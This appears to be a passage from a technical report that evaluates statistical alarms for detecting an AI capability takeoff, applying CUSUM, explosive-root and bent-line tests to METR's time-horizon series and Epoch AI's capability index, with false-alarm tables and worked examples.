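Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles*, use an end-of-sample test that needs no critical value from theory. They compute its statistic from only the last few changes in a series. The latest of m changes gets a weight of m, the one before it m − 1, and so on down to 1. The statistic is the sum of the weighted changes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.

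They first compute this for every window in a training period that contains no bubble. During monitoring, they raise an alarm when a new value exceeds the largest value from training. If nothing has changed, the largest value overall is equally likely to fall on any date, which gives a simple formula:

False-alarm rate = monitoring statistics / (training statistics + monitoring statistics)

With 90 training values and 10 monitoring values, the false-alarm rate is 10%. This rate holds approximately even if shocks are correlated or vary in size, and steady drift doesn't affect it. But the rate rises with every check, and it rises quickly when the training period is short. The next table applies the formula to monthly data.

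| Months before monitoring starts | First check, 5- / 10-month window | After 12 checks, 5- / 10-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (ECI from September 2024 to June 2026) | 7% / 25% | 48% / 80% |
| 40 (ECI from March 2023 to June 2026) | 3% / 5% | 28% / 36% |
| 219 (the published simulations) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 5% / 6% |

Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% over a year of monthly checks would take about 20 years of calm data, which no AI series has. Even the 40-month row is too favorable, because the pace changed in 2024, so those months were not all calm.

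The statistic can also be higher for steady growth than for accelerating growth. Four equal gains of 1 point give a value of 1.83, but gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points give 1.59, because the larger gains also raise the denominator.

Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne (2025), in *Real-time monitoring procedures for early detection of bubbles*, correct the denominator by replacing the changes in it with the residuals from a small regression inside each window, either on the level or on a time trend. The table below gives rough typical values for the illustrative index with a ten-month window.

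| Last ten months | Original statistic | Trend version |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Pace doubled once | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Gains growing by 10% a month | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The trend version reacts much more strongly to faster progress, but a one-time doubling and a takeoff give the same value.

### Adding up the gains

CUSUM monitoring, which Homm and Breitung (2012), in *Testing for Speculative Bubbles in Stock Markets*, proposed for bubbles, compares the total rise since the end of training with a boundary. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *CUSUM-Based Monitoring for Explosive Episodes in Financial Data*, give the rule for an alarm as:

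(yₜ − y_T) / σ̂ > √t × √(b + log(t/T))

Here T is the last training observation, t is the current one, and σ̂ is the estimated size of a typical change. The constant b is 4.6 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The boundary rises over time, so the false-alarm rate stays limited however long monitoring lasts.

This rule assumes no drift, so after a 36-month training period, about 30 months of completely steady progress would typically push the illustrative index across the boundary. Homm and Breitung's correction for a trend replaces each change with its difference from the average of all earlier changes, scaled to allow for the error in that average. Astill and colleagues repeated their simulations with this correction and got almost identical results.

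A boundary meant for endless monitoring is too strict for a short period, so Homm and Breitung recommend simulating the boundary for the actual sample. In the 2021 simulations, which had 219 training observations, a 10% false-alarm rate over the first 22 checks required a b of only 0.147, whereas the long-series formula would give about 3.2.

A simulated boundary allows a shorter training period, but the result then depends more on the assumption that shocks follow a bell curve. Monthly gains on a frontier series do not follow one, because most are zero and a few are large. Changing noise also causes false alarms, and their rate went from 10% to over 33% when the variance of the shocks rose fourfold around the start of monitoring. A version of the test that estimates the current noise level from recent changes in the series kept the rate to about 13%.

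If the noise is constant, though, CUSUM detects bubbles more often than the training-maximum rule, and it looks like the best of these schemes for the illustrative index. Suppose training lasts 36 months and a simulated boundary, with the trend correction, keeps false alarms to 5% over the following year. If monthly gains start growing by 10% a month when monitoring begins, the chance of an alarm within ten months is roughly 40%. It passes 50% in the eleventh month, when the index is rising almost three times as fast as before. If gains instead double once, the chance of an alarm within ten months is about 60%.

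This example favors CUSUM, because the takeoff starts as soon as monitoring does. *Asymptotic properties of bubble monitoring tests* (Kurozumi, 2020) extended the SADF and GSADF tests to monitoring and compared them with CUSUM. Kurozumi (2021) then found that CUSUM tends to raise an alarm sooner if the bubble begins early in the monitoring period, but loses this advantage if the bubble begins late. A likely reason is that the CUSUM total includes all the noise since monitoring began, which can hide the start of a late bubble.

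The 2026 paper by Astill and colleagues adds related series to the CUSUM regression. In its simulations, this greatly improved detection when the added series influenced the one being tested. For a capability index, the number of models tested each month might be a useful series to add, because more releases create more chances of a new record.

### Power while an episode is still under way

Many published power figures include bubbles that have already burst, but a takeoff alarm has to work while the episode is still growing. The Chow-type test from Homm and Breitung's paper suits this case because it assumes that explosive growth begins at an unknown date and continues to the end of the sample. In their simulations of a change from a unit root to an explosive root, it had the highest power of the tests they compared.

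Harvey, Leybourne and Sollis (2015), in *Recursive right-tailed unit root tests for an explosive asset price bubble*, compared this test with the SADF. They found that the tests' power can differ substantially depending on where the explosive period falls and whether it ends in a collapse. A combined rule that rejects when either test does, with suitable critical values, always had power close to that of the better test. For a capability index, both tests would need critical values simulated with drift. The Chow-type regression has no constant, so steady gains at high levels would register as explosive growth.

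Whitehouse and colleagues report power soon after explosive behavior begins. Their simulated series start near 100 and have shocks with a standard deviation of 1. Monitoring begins at observation 200, the root rises above 1 at observation 221, and the window covers ten changes. The table gives the share of series with an alarm by observation 224, after four explosive steps.

| Root | Original statistic | Regression on the level | Regression on a trend |
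|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 24% | 40% | 49% |
| 1.03 | 27% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.04 | 29% | 65% | 82% |

These shares include false alarms from before the bubble began. Without a bubble, about 13% of series would have raised an alarm by the same date, so more than half of the alarms behind the 24% in the first row would have occurred anyway.

The bubbles also begin with a sudden jump in slope, as in the earlier power simulations. With a root of 1.02, the average gain jumps from zero to 2 points, twice the standard deviation of the shocks. When gains on the illustrative index begin growing by 10% a month, the first month adds only 0.12 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Detection within four steps is therefore unrealistic for a takeoff that starts gradually.

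Making an alarm faster can make it less reliable. *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test* (Monschang and Wilfling, 2021) compared two real-time dating procedures based on the BSADF. The one that usually gave better start and end dates also often detected bubbles that did not exist. On Nasdaq data, both procedures' results depended on how often the data were sampled. An AI index would have the same problem, since the choice between monthly and quarterly steps is arbitrary.

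### The record in housing markets

According to Phillips and Shi, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses the BSADF test to produce an exuberance indicator for 23 national housing markets. They do not say what followed its alarms. Whitehouse and colleagues applied the training-maximum rule to past ratios of house prices to rents in 17 countries to show what alarms a similar system would have raised. Training data mostly began in 1972, and monitoring ran from early 1997 until the first alarm or early 2010.

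The version with a regression on the level raised an alarm in 14 of the 17 countries. As a check, the researchers later ran the GSADF test on the monitoring period:

| | GSADF finds explosive growth | GSADF finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 countries | Ireland, Norway |
| No alarm | Finland, Japan | Germany |

This agreement is encouraging, but a positive GSADF result does not prove there was a bubble, and the test responds to accelerating falls as well as rises. Japanese house prices fell for most of those years, so Japan may not be a missed bubble.

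For the United States, the alarm came in the first quarter of 1999, with a false-alarm rate of 10% by that date. House prices peaked nearly eight years later, at the end of 2006, which would have left plenty of time to act. But an official who saw no crash by 2002 could reasonably have dismissed the alarm as false. In April 2002, Greenspan told Congress that housing was not comparable to the stock market, because high transaction costs and limited arbitrage made bubbles less likely.

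The dates also depend on the version of the test. The original statistic raised an alarm for the United Kingdom in late 2003, almost four years later than the newer ones did, and raised none for Spain, Italy or Norway.

Even these housing data were not reliably calm during the training period. The GSADF test found explosive growth in eight of the 17 countries, which makes later alarms less likely. The researchers also excluded countries that would have had fewer than 50 observations when monitoring began, so the 40-month ECI record would have been too short to include.

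### What an alarm is worth

The rarer takeoff is, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. Suppose takeoff has a 5% chance of starting in a given year, and the alarm detects 80% of takeoffs and has a 5% false-alarm rate over the year. In 1,000 such years, it would detect 40 takeoffs and raise about 48 false alarms, so about 46% of alarms would be real.

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, as in simulations of Epoch AI's capability index, there would be 361 false alarms, and the chance that takeoff has begun after an alarm would be only 10%. The next table adds more realistic combinations for the illustrative index and a higher starting probability.

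| Alarm | Power | False-alarm rate | If takeoff had a 5% chance | If takeoff had a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test, well controlled | 80% | 5% | 46% | 80% |
| Strong test, poorly controlled | 80% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| CUSUM with a simulated boundary | 40% | 5% | 30% | 67% |
| Twelve uncorrected monthly tests | 45% | 12% | 16% | 48% |

An analyst who already thinks takeoff is fairly likely should therefore take the same alarm more seriously. Analysts should estimate the probability of takeoff before the alarm goes off, because afterward they may be tempted to change their estimate to fit the result.

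The table includes only false alarms during steady progress. Suppose a one-time doubling of the pace is also 5% likely and sets off the CUSUM alarm 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 years, the alarm would go off in 20 with a takeoff, 30 with a one-time doubling and 45 with steady progress. The chance that an alarm means takeoff then falls from 30% to 21%.

A year without an alarm is also weak evidence about whether takeoff has begun. With the same CUSUM alarm and a 5% starting probability, it lowers the chance only to about 3%.

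## METR's time horizon on two scales

The false-alarm rates given so far assume that the scale of the series is already chosen, but the test's result for METR's time horizon can depend on the scale. Measured in hours, the series has had an explosive root since it began in 2019, while its logarithm looks like a unit-root process with drift.

### How METR estimates the horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's human time. A model then attempts the same tasks, six times each under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

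log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = a/b.

With b at 0.69, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have even odds on a one-hour task, odds of 1 to 2 (33%) on a two-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task.

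Kwa and colleagues compute the 95% interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve many times. Repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

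The original suite had 170 tasks, and version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228. METR (2026) judged that the improvement justified a "slight change in the quantity being estimated."

The frontier series is about as short as Epoch's. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Only four came out before November 2023, so there is little data on the early trend. A few later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, have extended the series.

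### When models outgrow the tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. The upper end is especially uncertain because when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops below half.

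The longest tasks take about 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old plot, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, chosen for their difficulty.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates.

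This change of suite complicates a unit-root test because the first change in the series after the gap combines real progress with the effect of different tasks. An analyst could mistake the effect of the tasks for a jump in capability.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Such an error leaves the doubling time unchanged if it affects every model equally. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the doubling time could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test with public data.

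### The same progress on three scales

The next table shows an invented model series whose horizon starts at 7.5 minutes and doubles every seven months. The last column uses the logistic curve above with b = 0.69.

| Month | Horizon in hours | Doublings so far | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 3% |
| 14 | 0.5 | 2 | 11% |
| 28 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 42 | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| 56 | 32 | 8 | 89% |
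| 70 | 128 | 10 | 97% |

Measured in hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months is multiplied by 2^(1/7), or about 1.104, each month. The series therefore has an explosive root from the first month, and a right-tailed test would almost always reject a unit root. If monthly shocks are 0.2 doublings, the t-ratio would be around 7 after seven years, by a rough calculation.

In base-2 logarithms, the same series gains 0.143 doublings every month. The true β is 0, so this is just steady drift.

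Running the regression on the success rate in seven-month steps gives a β of 0.45 over the first five steps, −0.31 over the last five and −0.01 over all ten. The score appears explosive while it is low and seems to return to an average as it nears 100%, although the underlying pace of progress never changes. An alarm based on a percentage score would therefore tend to go off soon after a benchmark came out and stay silent once models had nearly solved it. Converting the scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), makes the path straight again.

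The definition of takeoff onset has the same problem because it depends on the scale used to measure growth. In hours, the monthly gain has kept rising since 2019, so the whole record would count as takeoff and the definition would give no early warning. On a log scale, takeoff means that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is more useful to watch for.

A single shift to faster doubling looks much less dramatic in logarithms than in hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months, with a possible speedup to four months in 2024. This speedup would raise the monthly root from 1.104 to 1.189 in hours, while in logarithms it would raise the drift from 0.143 to 0.25 doublings a month, and the drift would then stay constant. The test may still raise a false alarm, as it may with any change of slope.

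It is hard to tell whether there was only one such speedup. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The doubling time seems to be falling steadily, but each estimate comes from a few models, and the latest comes from a different set of tasks. A single speedup could also make the estimates decline gradually if some periods included models from both before and after it.

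Measurement error is another reason to use logarithms. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and an interval proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would run from 1.8 to 22 minutes. That is a span of 20 minutes, while the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 61 hours. When the horizon is measured in hours, the noise grows with it, which can itself cause false alarms.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

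Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 and 5.10 months, and so on. Together they add up to 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 70. No real quantity can follow this curve to the end, but it is a clear example of takeoff on the logarithmic scale.

The table compares this path with a steady seven-month doubling. The last column is a rough calculation of the chance that a single regression on the monthly logarithms raises an alarm. It assumes shocks of 0.2 doublings a month, no measurement error, and a critical value that gives a false-alarm rate of 5% under steady growth.

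| Doublings on the takeoff path | Month reached | Doublings at the steady pace | Lead in doublings | Horizon relative to steady pace | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 1.5 times | about 12% |
| 6 | 32.8 | 4.69 | 1.31 | 2.5 times | about 25% |
| 8 | 39.9 | 5.70 | 2.30 | 4.9 times | about 45% |
| 10 | 45.6 | 6.51 | 3.49 | 11 times | about 70% |

After two years, the takeoff path is only 0.56 of a doubling above the steady trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends from 1.2 doublings below the estimate to 2.5 above it. If a model on the takeoff path had a similar interval, the steady trend would stay inside it until about month 32. By then, the time horizon on the takeoff path would be doubling in less than four months.

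One model's interval exaggerates the uncertainty about the trend, because every model is tested on the same tasks and shares some of the error. But this comparison also assumes that the analyst knows the steady pace in advance. An analyst who doesn't could fit a six-month doubling to the first 24 months. That line matches the takeoff path at both ends and stays within 0.21 doublings, or about 16%, of it.

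The test could still give some warning. At month 40, the chance of an alarm is about 45%, and the curve is 30 months from diverging. But the horizon has grown 256-fold by then. If it started at 12 hours, it would be about 3,070 hours, or a year and a half of full-time human work. Whether an alarm at that point counts as early depends on what models with such a horizon can do.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

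In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a common argument that doubling times should shrink. A model that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last. One reader replied that people don't work this way, because a junior developer who handles multiweek tasks well won't necessarily run a years-long project as well as a senior developer.

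Todd considered the evidence inconclusive after Mythos was released. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for 50% success but well within the interval, and it was on or slightly below the trend for 80% success. Mythos seemed further ahead, but it was a single model, and its lead may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

The evidence for faster progress has strengthened since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was substantially speeding up research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration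 compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

That argument holds only if its premise is true, and the doubled pace could also be a one-time speedup. METR adds that much of the evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The case for compounding therefore relies more on the mechanism, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, than on the shape of any curve so far.

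Some specific predictions of faster-than-exponential growth have failed. In 2025, *tdko's Shortform* reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6 reached only about one hour at 80% in early 2026. This is evidence against a curve that steep, but only weak evidence against slower acceleration, because the example above would have been only half a doubling ahead of trend after two years.

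METR's own comparison has the same limitation. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential hyperbola. But a takeoff that began in 2024 or 2025 would barely have changed the curve's shape by then.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey suggests using the physicist Didier Sornette's model of financial bubbles. In its main term, the logarithm of the horizon depends on (t_c − t)^m, where t_c is the date of a predicted regime change. An m of 1 gives METR's exponential, while an m between 0 and 1 gives growth that speeds up toward t_c. The path with shrinking doubling times is the limiting case as m approaches 0.

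This model is appealing because it can be tested before t_c. An estimated m outside the range 0 to 1 would count against it, as would the absence of the oscillations it predicts, which get closer together as t_c approaches. But the full model has seven parameters, and Runchey accepts that METR's series is too short to estimate them.

### The S-curve hypothesis

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues the opposite. Its simplest curve has an inflection point on June 6, 2025, after which the horizon grows by less each month and eventually levels off.

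This result depends partly on scale, because the paper measures errors in units of time instead of logarithms. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, so missing it by 10% gives an error of about 14 minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 gives an error of only 4 minutes. After squaring, the 10% miss on GPT-5 counts about 12 times as much as the twofold miss on GPT-4. In logarithms, it would count about one-fiftieth as much. The paper's curve therefore fits the last few models closely and can fit the early ones poorly.

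Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Such a curve is symmetric, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. An inflection in June 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour and a half, implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that.

The paper also models the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. In this model, the inflection point for reasoning falls on June 6, 2026. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown so far.

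The general argument is stronger. The paper proves that the product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point. A long exponential trend could therefore depend on new breakthroughs, and would end when they stopped. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust confident extrapolation, but accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible. METR replies that the data show no slowdown, and that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings for a fitted S-curve.

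### Whether any scale has meaningful intervals

A more radical objection is that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one extra hour, one doubling or one index point may not always represent the same gain in capability. The measures might still rank models correctly, but a ranking alone cannot show acceleration, which depends on the size of successive gains.

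Measured in hours, Opus 4.6 raised the time horizon from about five to about 12, a larger gain than all earlier AI systems combined. Few people would say that one version update mattered more than the entire history of the field. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, and it may be natural if the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. But in that case, the steady doubling of the time horizon might only reflect how human working time relates to difficulty, while AI ability rises linearly.

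The objection also applies to the takeoff path. If D is the number of doublings so far, an analyst could replace it with 1 − 0.9^D, which preserves the ranking of every model. On this scale, the takeoff path rises in a straight line, by 1/70 a month, while the steady seven-month trend appears to slow down.

Nguyen and Fithian found a real case of uneven intervals, in which tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would cross the easy stretch quickly and then seem to slow down. Another such stretch could exist among tasks longer than 30 hours, and a series crossing it would look like the start of a takeoff.

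But their work also partly supports the logarithmic scale. They estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. In their model, one extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, so intervals on the logarithmic scale have a meaning within METR's suite.

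That meaning may not extend to other work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

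Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. On the takeoff path, the tenth doubling arrives at month 46 instead of month 70, and changing the scale of the axis doesn't change those dates.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. A 40-hour horizon would therefore be near the 80th percentile on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. That would be mildly surprising, but far from proof of acceleration.

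The forecast still needs a scale, because analysts have to decide which past trend to extend. They should therefore choose the scale and the expected trend before the data arrive. For the time horizon, a logarithmic scale is the best available choice, and analysts should interpret an alarm on that scale only as a sign that the doubling time on METR's tasks is shrinking.

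## Epoch AI's capability index: simulated accelerations and the one of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on far more tests than METR's time horizon, and its developers have measured how often an acceleration alarm goes off by mistake. The index also contains one real acceleration, in 2024, that can be used to test such an alarm.

### From benchmark scores to a single index

A single benchmark makes a poor long-run series, because early models score near 0% on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and uses one equation:

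score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1 per index point, models at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The equation converts these uneven gains in score back into equal gains in capability.

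Benchmarks of different difficulty can be placed on one scale because some models have been tested on several of them. A model with results on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one links the models tested on only one of the two. The researchers excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, leaving 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

The equation contains no dates, so the roughly straight rise of the frontier over time is a finding and not an assumption. Capability on this scale closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85). A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for the horizon, and an upward bend to a shrinking one.

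The distances between models are less certain than their order. The researchers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where the best models score on benchmarks that are much too hard or too easy for them.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a similar scale to measure the price of AI services. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (0.998, where 1 means identical). But it changed the spacing between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a fall of 0.73 in the main estimate. An explosive-root test depends on the same spacing, so a stable ranking is no evidence that the test's result is stable.

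The spacing also changes each time Epoch re-estimates the index. Globaia, which charts the index, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. In November 2026, Epoch moved to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H's *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) appeared a week later. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score has no finite capability, and an analyst has to treat it as, say, 99% or 99.9%, which have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. Perfect scores mostly belong to the newest models, whose index scores matter most for an alarm.

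### The simulated detection trial

The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. The trial worked as follows, with example settings from the paper:

1. Spread 600 models evenly over ten years. Their capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date, after which the pace multiplies. Add random noise.
2. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises in a straight line throughout.
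3. Give each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and keep only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. Estimate capabilities from the scores alone, as with real data.
5. Fit a line with one bend to the frontier models, and let the fit choose the date of the bend. Raise an alarm if the slope after the bend, divided by the slope before it, exceeds a threshold.

The amount of data is realistic. A quarter of 30 benchmarks is 7.5 results per model, and the real dataset has 7.4.

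With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The size of the acceleration hardly affected how long it took to detect. A fourfold increase in pace was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. One possible reason is that models far ahead of the benchmarks score above 95% on most of them, and the simulation discards those scores. Another is that many of the quick detections were due to chance.

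The false alarms support the second explanation. On simulated data without acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

A detection time of two to three months is also hard to believe for the real index. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came every seven or eight weeks, so three months would contain only one or two. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would be 3.5 points above its old trend after three months, but Epoch's 90% prediction interval for November 2026 extends six points above the trend.

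The simulated noise follows a bell curve, which may produce too few large errors. The real errors passed one statistical test for a bell curve but failed three others. Large errors affect a frontier series more than an average, because a model is more likely to set a record when its error is large and positive.

### Why a free breakpoint raises so many alarms

The invented series 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 illustrates the problem. Its underlying trend rises 1 point per step, and each value is half a point above or below that trend. All the values are then shifted down by half a point to make them whole numbers. For each possible step, the table gives the best-fitting line that bends there.

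| Bend at step | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 3.8 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.64 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.71 | 1.9 | 1.37 |

The fit chooses step 3, where the squared errors are smallest, and reports that the pace rose 2.5 times. The true pace never changed.

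Seven errors of half a point can fall in 128 equally likely patterns. If the analyst fixes the bend at step 3 in advance, the later slope is more than twice the earlier one in 5 of them, or 4%. If the bend can go at step 2, 3 or 4, whichever fits best, the share is about 10%, and if it can go at any step from 1 to 5, the share is about 28%.

Bends near either end of the series cause most of the extra alarms. A bend near the end leaves only one or two points to determine the later slope, so one model that scores high by chance can double it. A bend near the start leaves the earlier slope just as poorly determined, and if that slope is almost flat, even an ordinary pace afterward gives a very large ratio of later to earlier slope.

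The threshold doesn't account for any of this. It sets how large the change in pace must be regardless of how uncertain the estimate is, so a ratio of 2.5 from three models counts as much as one from thirty.

A fixed threshold also detects real accelerations unreliably. The threshold used on real data was 2. If the pace exactly doubles, even a very precise estimate of the ratio will be above 2 only about half the time. Early estimates are noisier in both directions, which probably explains some of the fast detections.

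The paper suggests trying time-series methods instead, and the GSADF would be one example. Like the bent-line method, it searches many windows, but its critical value accounts for the search. The bent-line method could do the same if an analyst simulated steady progress and raised the threshold until only 5% of the simulated series crossed it. That would fix the false alarms, but detection would take longer than two to three months.

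### The acceleration of 2024

On the real index, the method places a bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward, 1.95 times as fast. One unit is about 24 points on the scale Epoch AI now publishes, so those rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI reported about 8 and 15 points a year when it announced the acceleration.

A ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2, so the detector would have missed the clearest acceleration in the index, even though it raises an alarm on more than a third of steady series. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

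The April date is earlier than the most obvious cause, OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The shape of the fitted curve may explain the earlier date. Epoch AI's separate trend lines give 132.6 for non-reasoning models and 137.3 for reasoning models on September 12, 2024. The gap is almost five points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. A line that bends but doesn't jump has to steepen before September to cover that distance.

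Companies may also have started to train harder for well-known benchmarks. The researchers compared benchmarks on which AI companies report results with those on which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about two months of progress. This difference could be due to chance, so it is unlikely to account for a doubling of the pace.

A change of leader can also bend the frontier. Suppose one company starts at 10 points and gains 1 a month, while another starts at 0 and gains 2 a month. The frontier rises by 1 point a month until month 10 and by 2 points a month afterward, though neither company has sped up. If every company improves along its own straight line, the frontier can bend only upward.

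In November 2026, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offered a related explanation for the real data. The 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier is not in the third and fastest stage of a continuing acceleration.

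Epoch's scores fit this description fairly well. Anthropic gained 27 points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 12 a year. It gained another 27 by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 24 a year. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last model of each period, but they are a reason to run any alarm on each company's models as well as on the overall frontier.

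### Eight curves and an explosive root

The comparison of eight curves that Epoch AI published in April 2026 used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code and get only five attempts

The table lists the eight curves. The last two columns show how the definitions of takeoff onset and explosive root apply to each, assuming that any upward bend is real.

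| Curve | Formula | Takeoff onset? | Explosive root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | No | No |
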